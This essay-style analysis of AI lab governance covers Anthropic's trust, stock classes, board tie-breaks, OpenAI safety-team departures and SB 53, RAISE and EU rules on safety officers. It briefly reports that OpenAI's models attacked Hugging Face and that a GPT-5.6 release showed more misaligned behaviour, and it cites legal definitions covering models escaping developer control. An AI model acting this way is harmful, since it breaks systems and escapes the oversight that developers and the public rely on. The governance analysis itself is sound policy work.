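Suppose Jared Kaplan, presumably still the RSO, refuses to approve a Risk Report, and Amodei replaces him with someone who approves it. The trustees could request a review of that report and reject any reviewer who seemed too close to management. If the reviewer then agreed with Kaplan, the trustees would have independent evidence to put before the directors and wouldn't have to rely on the company's own account.

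However, the review would probably arrive after the release, and Anthropic could publish it and carry on. The trustees therefore have a say in choosing a reviewer whose opinion management can ignore, but not in choosing the RSO, whose approval the policy requires.

Anthropic must also warn the trust before taking certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post about the charter in force before the listing, gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The warning is presumably meant to give the trustees time to act through their directors. Replacing the RSO isn't among the examples. Requiring a warning for that too would take management little effort, and the trustees wouldn't have to wait for their next regular briefing to hear about it.

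### The founders' 50.1%

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and most of the complexity comes from separating votes from money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
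| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | LTBT | Elects and removes four directors | No |

Shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder objects. Issuing more stock doesn't reduce that percentage. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so won't reduce their control.

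A company called Founder LLC holds the share. Popular AI lists its seven initial members as the Amodei siblings, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish (the previous RSO), Christopher Olah, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, points out that Mann isn't included, though Anthropic still considers him a co-founder.

If Amodei removed Kaplan as RSO, Kaplan would keep his vote in Founder LLC. He and three other founders would form a majority of the seven and could vote the whole 50.1% against keeping Amodei on the board.

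That would be an extreme step among people who have worked together for years, and it wouldn't by itself remove Amodei as chief executive, since the board decides that. Still, the possibility gives Amodei another reason to settle a dispute with this particular RSO.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Say three founders want to re-elect a director, three don't, and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favor the director, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the director wins. In this case the public's votes decide the outcome, but the prospectus warns that Class A holders generally can't affect an election "regardless of how they vote".

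The listing made it easier for public shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and mission. It lowered the holding they need to $2 million worth of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

The trust's share has no expiration date, but the founders lose theirs once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, and directors will serve three-year terms. Shareholders normally need cause to remove directors with staggered terms, so the public would not simply inherit the founders' control.

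### Can anyone overrule the trust?

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that founders and employees together can. This fits the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, which says Class E stock gives employees a vote "only on certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections, and they presumably include the trust's powers.

By contrast, the charter in force before the listing had, by loops' reading, no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. The Class T stock could be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several classes of stock. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was private in early October. Anthropic had acknowledged since 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without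 the trustees' consent.

Some reports put the threshold at 85%. If that number refers to the general vote, it is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's account. The founders have 50.1%, so they would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of all Class A votes, and employees are unlikely to hold that many. The 85% might describe the employees' separate vote, or an older rule that the new charter replaced. Until someone matches it to a clause in the charter or the trust agreement, it is safer to rely on who must agree than on the percentage.

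The founders can't abolish the trust without the employees' agreement. How much this protects the trust depends on the dispute. If the founders wanted to drop the trust to please investors, many employees might refuse. But the founders would have most reason to overrule the trust after its directors had dismissed Amodei, and employees might then side with him, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in November 2023. Unlike OpenAI's staff, Anthropic's would have a formal vote.

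A second private document could limit the trust without any vote. The trust appears to be a party to a voting agreement, and loops suggests that this agreement may oblige the trustees to choose directors in a particular way. There is no evidence that it does. Even so, someone who knows only that the trust elects four directors can't be sure how freely it chooses them.

If the Class T stock disappeared, or someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But those provisions leave directors a lot of discretion, and different people would choose the directors.

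### How a 3–3 vote would end

In early October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats and six directors. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The chief executive could break a tie among the directors, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

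With the listing, the general vote now fills all three seats that the trust doesn't control, so the founders also decide who fills the one that used to belong to preferred shareholders. It is unclear whether the trust has filled its vacancy since October and whether the new charter kept the tie-breaking rule. The example below assumes that the seat is still vacant, that the rule still applies, and that the three directors elected by the trust vote together against the other three.

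If Kaplan, the RSO, refused to approve a release, Amodei could replace him without the board's approval, unless the board had reserved that decision for itself. Directors who objected would need a majority to stop him. If three of the six directors objected, Amodei could break the tie against them, but their motion would fail even without his tie-breaking vote, because under Delaware law a board normally acts by a majority of the directors present.

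The tie-break matters more if Anthropic requires the board's consent to remove the RSO. Amodei would then need a majority to dismiss Kaplan, and a 3–3 vote would ordinarily block the dismissal. With the tie-break, Amodei could dismiss Kaplan on the same vote, so the consent rule would not protect the RSO when the board is evenly split.

Amodei owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and a successful release might raise their price. Kaplan's supporters could argue that this is a conflict of interest, but the other shareholders would gain in proportion, and courts don't usually treat an interest that all shareholders have in common as a conflict. Disagreeing with a subordinate probably isn't a conflict either.

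A better rule would require consent from most of the directors the trust elected, or from the board's safety and risk committee, so that Amodei's tie-break would be irrelevant. In October that committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust.

If the same three directors move to dismiss Amodei, the motion gets three votes out of six, which is not a majority. Amodei can't break the tie because he has a conflict of interest, and nobody else can break it, so he stays.

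The result could change if the conflict also kept Amodei from casting an ordinary vote. If he left the meeting, five directors would remain, enough for a quorum on a seven-seat board, and a vote of 3–2 would dismiss him. If he stayed in the room and abstained, three votes would still fall short of a majority of the six directors present. The conflict rule that loops describes covers only the tie-break, so these details would depend on the bylaws.

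Under the October rules, a 3–3 tie favors Amodei in both votes. One more director on the trust's side would reverse both results, because a 4–3 majority could protect Kaplan or dismiss Amodei. The trustees could create that majority by filling their empty seat, unless it is the one that needs someone else's approval.

The trustees hadn't filled the vacant seat in more than four months. Narasimhan joined the board in April and Kreps left in May, so directors elected by the trust formed a majority for less than two of the eight months after it gained the right to elect one. The trustees may have been looking carefully for the right person. But until they fill the seat, the directors elected by the trust are not a majority, and a dispute over a release could begin and end in a week.

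### Would the trustees use their power?

Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He notes that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz worries that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The current membership supports this, since the four trustees have impressive careers in global health, national security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for work on the dangers of advanced AI.

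That matters because the release dispute depends on technical evidence. Trustees who can't tell whether a safeguard is adequate will tend to trust whoever explains it to them, usually management. Their power over outside reviews lets them get a second explanation, but they would first have to suspect that they needed one.

Other critics think guardians of this kind have too much power. Fortune (2026) quotes Fried's complaint that the guardians in Unilever's arrangement with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's could do what they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". The article compares this to OpenAI's structure before its 2025 restructuring. Anthropic seems to address this problem with the override. But making it easier for founders and employees to overrule the trustees leaves the trustees less able to act against a chief executive whom both groups support.

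The argument for the trust is that controlling the board is the strongest form of power over a company. A majority of the directors can do more than veto a release. They can also dismiss the chief executive, reserve the RSO's appointment for themselves or pay for a larger safety team. Directors have access to the company's information and a legal duty to use it well, whereas trustees with a direct veto would need their own technical staff and would have to learn about each model quickly.

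This is persuasive about formal power, but the trustees' power to replace directors is much too drastic for most disputes. Few people would replace a director because a model came out three weeks too early, and fewer still would risk a fight over the chief executive's job. Amodei can count on that restraint, so he could win a series of small disagreements with an RSO without giving the trustees a good enough reason to act.

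The trust probably has more influence when it chooses directors than when it threatens to remove them. A director who regularly meets the RSO without Amodei present, and asks what management has turned down, could learn of a disagreement in time to settle it. The trustees can look for that habit in candidates for the board seat they have had to fill since May.

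## Losing a safety role through reorganization, reassignment or resignation

At least three people have led OpenAI's preparedness team since the company set it up in 2023. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI didn't dismiss any of them. All three moved to other work inside the company. A rule that only limited dismissals wouldn't have applied to these moves, and a director who only asked about dismissals wouldn't have learned of them.

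### How a role can end without a dismissal

A company can remove a safety officer from the role without firing them. It can dissolve the officer's team, move the officer to another job, perhaps with a more senior title, or gradually give other managers so much of the officer's work that very little is left. It can also place a new executive between the officer and the chief executive, so that the officer's objections have to get past that person first. Sometimes the officer resigns after losing an argument, without the company taking any of these steps.

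How much of this a rule would catch depends on whether it limits only firing or any removal from the post.

| What happens | Rule against firing the officer | Rule against removal from the post |
|---|---|---|
| The company dissolves the officer's team | Doesn't apply if the officer gets other work | Applies if the post disappears too |
| The company moves the officer to another job | Doesn't apply | Applies |
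| The company splits the officer's duties | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the officer loses the post |
| The company adds a new superior | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| The officer resigns after losing an argument | Rarely applies | Rarely applies |

An officer who resigns because the company has made the job intolerable can sometimes claim that the resignation amounted to a dismissal, but losing an argument about priorities almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

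A duty to notify the board when a safety officer leaves would close most of these gaps if it also covered changes to the officer's duties, staff or reporting line. But AI developers reorganize often, and directors who get these notices every few weeks may stop reading them.

In the release dispute, dissolving a team would probably take too long to affect a launch planned for this month, though it could make the next launch easier. A new superior can immediately withdraw the officer's objection. The officer would keep the same title and salary, so there would be no removal to complain about.

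### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to keep AI systems under control once they become much smarter than people. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, led the team until both left in May 2024. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research.

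Leike explained his departure publicly, saying that he and OpenAI's leadership had long disagreed about the company's core priorities until they "finally reached a breaking point". He accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". The team also seems never to have received the computing power OpenAI had promised, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism.

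Leike's disagreement with OpenAI is the best documented of those involving its safety leaders in this period. He described a long argument about priorities but didn't say that he had opposed a particular release. He resigned and was not removed, so protection against removal would not have helped him. An enforceable claim to the promised computing power might have kept him at the company.

According to Morris, Altman decided to dismantle the team. Lawfare's commentary concludes that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a team that loses both its leaders within days is hard to keep together, and the company kept the remaining researchers. Still, OpenAI could have appointed new leaders and given them the computing power.

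OpenAI did something similar that October, after Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned. He had been there more than six years and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI disbanded his team, and part of its work went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024). In both cases the team disappeared after its leader left. A safety team that depends this heavily on one person may not survive that person's resignation, even if management did not intend to close it.

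### Three heads of preparedness

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's preparedness team to test models for catastrophic risks before release. In July 2024, OpenAI's leadership told staff that it had moved him to another role in its research organization, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His new work concerned AI reasoning, and OpenAI did not announce the move publicly.

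An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that the move was particularly alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one person's judgment of the move's effect and doesn't explain the reason for it. There is no public record of Mądry objecting to a release or of Altman wanting him gone.

Management reassigned Mądry while he was one of the five executives on the board's new Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee was in the middle of its 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, so management was reassigning a member of a board committee that was examining management's own work. The directors may have agreed to the reassignment, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone asked them.

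Two other executives on the committee also led safety work. John Schulman, the head of alignment science, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November and later co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. All three safety leaders left their posts within about six months of joining the committee. The chief scientist and the head of security were still in the same or similar roles the following April.

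Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded Mądry, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work. Around March 2025, Candela gave up the post to become what he called an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had moved into management in 2009 and missed hands-on work.

Candela's departure coincided with a division of the duties his post had covered. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had spread preparedness work across several teams and consolidated governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which Sandhini Agarwal then chaired. A rule against removing Candela would have had no effect, since he apparently wanted to go.

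OpenAI was still looking for a head of preparedness in December 2025, and it is unclear who, if anyone, had led the work as a whole since Candela. A long vacancy can weaken oversight as much as a removal, because it leaves no one in the post to object. Neither kind of rule in the table would require a company to fill a vacancy.

Dylan Scandinaro became head of preparedness in February 2026 and held the job for about six months at most. In mid-August, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that he was no longer in the role. He reportedly moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, one of the three dangers that OpenAI's framework tracks. This looks less like sidelining than Mądry's move did, but the new job covers only part of the old one. Nothing published indicates that Scandinaro had disagreed with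 management.

### Who left in July 2026

Within a few days in July 2026, news sites reported that OpenAI was losing its "safety chief" and its "head of safety", who were two different people. Gizmodo lists the exit of Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, four days before that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

On July 9, Chang (2026) wrote in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that a top safety and policy executive would leave on July 24. The news about Heidecke came out the day after that article, so Chang probably meant Achiam.

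Achiam had already lost one safety role that year. Altman had put him in charge of a new mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam chief futurist. He resigned about five months later, in July. According to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), he gave no single reason, and OpenAI named no replacement. If he lost influence, it was probably when his title changed in February rather than when he resigned.

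Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Weng in 2024. Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, reported that Heidecke's departure followed a reorganization that brought safety and research closer together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead for the second time in less than two years.

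According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, Glaese reports to Chen. So unless OpenAI has changed the structure since July, an objection from Jain has to go through two research executives before it reaches Altman.

Chen argued for the change on the grounds that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. This is a serious argument, because a separate safety team may learn of a problem only when fixing it would mean retraining the model, and by then management will be much less willing to listen.

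But Glaese is now responsible for research as well as safety, and could settle a conflict between them before anyone above her heard of it. Her background in alignment makes her more likely to take safety objections seriously, though a successor might not share it.

Heidecke's reasons for leaving aren't public. He may have disliked the new structure, or he may have decided to leave first, which gave Chen a convenient time to reorganize. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same week and said the model showed more worrying misaligned behavior than earlier models, but there is no report that Heidecke opposed the launch.

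Agarwal also left in July, which attracted far less attention. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) mentions her exit in one sentence and describes her as a former leader of safety teams. It is unclear whether she still chaired the SAG, but if she did, her exit left the group without a chair in the same month that the safety teams lost their leader. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left by mid-August after less than a year.

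### Did OpenAI disband the preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, pointing to the research leaders who report to Jain. The newspaper didn't withdraw its report.

*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two accounts agree on how the work is organized, with senior staff within existing teams responsible for particular risks. The work continues, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The article relied on the Financial Times, and a later update concedes that OpenAI should have had a chance to comment before publication.

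Whether these people still form a team remains in dispute. The Financial Times reports that a different person is responsible for each subject and that no single team sees all the risks together. OpenAI could answer that Jain sees them together, and that several specialists with the same boss are a team in any ordinary sense. According to Calcalist, the company said it was building safety more deeply into development, not retreating from it.

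Both descriptions could be broadly accurate. Splitting the work by subject has advantages, since an expert on viruses has little to add to a test of hacking skills and may do better work alongside other biologists. It is a disadvantage when a model's dangers span several subjects, or when three specialists each have moderate doubts that would add up to an objection if one person heard them all. A head of preparedness with no other duties was well placed to notice such cases. Jain can notice them too, but also has to manage the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

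Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly defended the change, but it isn't clear which executive decided on it. There is also no public record of anyone on the team objecting.

### A resignation at Anthropic

Fewer cases are documented at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and published his letter to colleagues on X. Hawley (2026) reports in *A 'World in Peril'* that Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", including AI and bioweapons, and also cited pressures within the organization.

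As far as anyone outside knows, Sharma himself decided to leave. His letter's mention of organizational pressures suggests some dissatisfaction with Anthropic, but much of the concern he expressed was about the state of the world. He wasn't the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), so his resignation did not remove one of the two approvals that a Risk Report needs.

### Why departures are weak evidence of punishment

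Only some of these people are known to have disagreed with their employers, and the clearest statements of disagreement came from people who had resigned. It isn't publicly known whether management consulted a board in any of these cases.

| Case | Who made the decision | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Leike resigned; OpenAI then dissolved the team | Documented in his own statement |
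| Mądry, July 2024 | OpenAI's leadership | Inferred |
| Brundage, October 2024 | Brundage resigned; OpenAI then disbanded the team | Documented in part, over publishing |
| Candela, about March 2025 | Candela, by his own account | None known |
| Sharma (Anthropic), February 2026 | Sharma | General concerns only |
| Achiam, February and July 2026 | OpenAI dissolved the team; Achiam later resigned | None known |
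| Heidecke, July 2026 | OpenAI reorganized; who initiated his exit is unclear | Inferred |
| Scandinaro, summer 2026 | Probably OpenAI's management | None known |

A departure alone can't show whether someone was punished or made an ordinary move, because a company would probably describe both in much the same words. This applies to the change of RSO at Anthropic in 2024 and to the departures listed here, though a list like this looks damning and critics of OpenAI often present it that way.

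Executives outside safety also left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, including its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, who had been on medical leave. Axios quotes one source who called these wider exits an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, while Brockman presented them as a change in the company's focus. Either explanation could also apply to some of the safety departures. Showing that OpenAI treated safety leaders differently would require comparing their turnover with that of other executives of similar rank and tenure, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

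High turnover is better evidence of unhappiness than of punishment, because safety staff who lose every argument with their employer can quit without anyone being removed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by that August. Losing nearly half of such a group within months is hard to explain as ordinary turnover. But even Kokotajlo, a severe critic of the company, said that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

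Better evidence would be a written objection to a particular model, proof that the person who ordered the move had read it, and a successor who dropped the objection. Outsiders have none of this evidence for the cases in the table. Its absence doesn't prove that nothing happened, because the companies hold most of the relevant documents and the people who moved to other jobs inside OpenAI had good reason to stay quiet.

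Even an open dismissal can leave the reason in dispute, as when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. Tomek Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Mikita Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of what the researchers had shared.

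A rule requiring cause would at least have applied here, though it might not have saved their jobs, since a serious breach of confidentiality is cause for dismissal almost anywhere. But if the rule had also required the SSC's consent, OpenAI would have had to show its directors what the three had disclosed and explain why sharing it with METR was outside Korbak's job.

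## What AI laws and codes require on appointment and dismissal

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with how developers manage severe risks, but none specifies who must appoint a safety officer, and none requires a company to show cause or get the board's consent before removing one. The closest protection against dismissal is SB 53's whistleblower rule, which helps an officer who reports a danger much more than one who only refuses to approve a release.

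### California's duty to follow a published framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The main duties in *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

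Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", and the law has no other rule on who fills internal safety roles. A developer could satisfy it with a single officer or a committee, and perhaps with an "appropriate governance function", which Google DeepMind's framework mentions but does not identify.

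Once a developer publishes a framework, though, it must follow it. If the company departs from the framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. No one else, including the officer, can sue for that penalty. For companies large enough to be covered by the law, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity would probably do more harm than the fine.

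SB 53 could therefore enforce a rule against dismissing a safety officer, but only if the developer had adopted one. If a framework required the board's consent to remove the officer, the company would break state law if its chief executive removed the officer without that consent. A framework with no rule on removal creates no such risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the governance section short.

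A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore abolish an officer's veto and release a model before explaining either. Replacing the officer probably wouldn't count as a change to the framework.

Whether breaking a safety policy also breaks SB 53 depends partly on which document the company treats as its framework under that law. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for legal compliance, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically a breach of state law. OpenAI's compliance document refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for deployment governance, which makes it easier to argue that those governance rules are binding. But the rules let the chief executive overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so overruling it would break neither document.

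### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendments brought the act closer to SB 53. The duty on internal governance is almost word for word the same, though New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". A regulator could reasonably argue that a detailed description would identify who makes the decision.

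The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private parties no right to sue, and it has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York would have to rely on the state's general employment law.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming three contact people, the first of whom answers the government's questions. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. A developer might therefore have to report a new contact person but not a new safety officer.

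New York could close that gap without passing another law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A requirement to report a safety officer's departure during a review seems to fit that description, though a developer might argue that it goes beyond what the legislature intended.

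### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU code contains the most detail on internal roles, but developers don't have to sign it. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the act's rules on these models, including by demanding information and recalling a model.

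The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts and describes who would normally hold each.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or another independent body |
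| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including by assessing risks | An executive who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the risk management is adequate | Internal auditors, with outside ones where appropriate |

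Under this division, the executives who build a model may also manage its risks, but someone else at a similar level checks them. Meta's Chief AI Officer would fit "ownership" well but couldn't also do the monitoring. The same presumably applies to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), Jared Kaplan, who is also the chief science officer, and to Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety at OpenAI. These companies may have given the monitoring job to other people for EU purposes, and the code leaves some room to adapt the arrangement to a company's structure.

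Under the code, a company's management bodies should make sure that people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never got the computing power it was promised.

The code's provisions on independence are looser. Under the code, companies should give staff who assess risks enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge those risks without bias, and should let staff challenge decisions. A chief executive who replaced an officer for objecting would violate the spirit of these provisions, but the code doesn't limit who may appoint or remove the monitoring executive. If the replacement, like the previous officer, had no research or product duties, the company's structure would match the code as well as it had before.

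### Who the whistleblower rule covers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The term should include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI's head of safety and most members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. It doesn't include directors, trustees or outside evaluators, who aren't employees of the developer. The protection applies at developers above the computing threshold, even if their revenue is below $500 million.

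To qualify, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that it "has violated" the law's requirements, which include following its own framework.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that only makes human hackers more effective may fall outside this definition, even though that danger might lead a safety officer to recommend limiting the model to vetted security firms.

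The choice of recipient matters just as much.

| What the officer does | Does SB 53's whistleblower rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Reports a danger to the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| Warns a superior in writing, with reasons | Probably |
| Tells an outside evaluator or a journalist | No |
| Refuses to approve a release without giving reasons | No |

The first two answers assume that the officer reasonably believes there is a danger or violation of the kind the law covers.

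OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a harder case because it belongs to the Foundation, not to the company that employs the safety staff. A court would have to decide whether its members have "authority over" the employee. Anthropic's trustees would be even less likely to qualify as recipients.

Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. METR isn't among the recipients covered by SB 53's whistleblower rule, so the rule probably wouldn't protect that communication even if all of it concerned a grave danger.

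Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the investigation of their reports, and share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A report need not be shared with an executive accused in it. Directors therefore get some information that management might prefer to withhold, though perhaps only after the release. Anthropic's anti-retaliation policy adds further channels.

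### Reporting a danger and refusing to approve

Suppose a safety officer in California believes that a finished model could, by itself, carry out cyberattacks that cause billions of dollars in damage. The officer reports this to the attorney general, and the chief executive dismisses them a week later.

This officer has a good case. They would first have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, and the timing would help them do so. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the officer anyway for legitimate reasons. It might meet that demanding standard if the officer had seriously breached confidentiality in a matter unrelated to the report.

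A court can grant the officer temporary relief before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and it must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The text doesn't mention reinstatement, but an order returning the officer to work seems possible. An officer who wins can also recover attorney's fees.

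Moving the officer to another job might also count as retaliation, because the law covers more than dismissals. But a judge may be more willing to protect an officer's salary than to restore their power to approve releases.

SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties after a violation but gives no one the power to block a model's release, so the officer could win the lawsuit when the public was already using the model.

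Suppose the officer refuses to sign but reports nothing to anyone outside the company, and the chief executive appoints a new officer who signs the same day. If the framework has no rule on replacing the officer, the company has followed it. The whistleblower rule doesn't apply either, because refusing to sign doesn't by itself disclose any information.

An officer who gave the chief executive a memo explaining their reasons is in a stronger position, because a warning to a superior can count as a disclosure. But the memo would have to describe a specific and substantial danger. If it said only that the safeguards fell short of the framework, the officer would be warning of a future violation, and the whistleblower rule covers violations only after they happen.

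California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. It may therefore protect an officer who refuses to approve a release without adequate safeguards, if that release would breach the company's published framework. The same could apply to an officer who refuses to sign a risk assessment they know is false, since SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In release disputes, though, the evidence is usually ambiguous, and the company could say that it disagreed with the officer's judgment and replaced them with someone whose judgment it considered better.

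The law therefore protects an officer who goes to the authorities more than one who quietly does the job the framework assigns. An officer who expects a dispute would be wise to describe the danger in writing before refusing to approve a release. I doubt the legislature intended this, because it was protecting people who reveal information, and an officer can veto a release without revealing any.

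### Evaluators inside the company

Current proposals focus more on outside evaluators than on a developer's own officers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which began earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but its argument is sound.

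In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would also test the most capable models. The government could block a release or even internal training if the risk was unacceptable, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

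That blocking power would affect the release dispute more than any protection for the officer's job would. The officer could report a danger to someone able to stop the release, and replacing the officer afterward wouldn't undo the report.

Requiring companies to admit evaluators doesn't settle who chooses them, and at present Anthropic chooses its own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun working with this kind of access, and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

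The terms of METR's access to Anthropic are fairly generous. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

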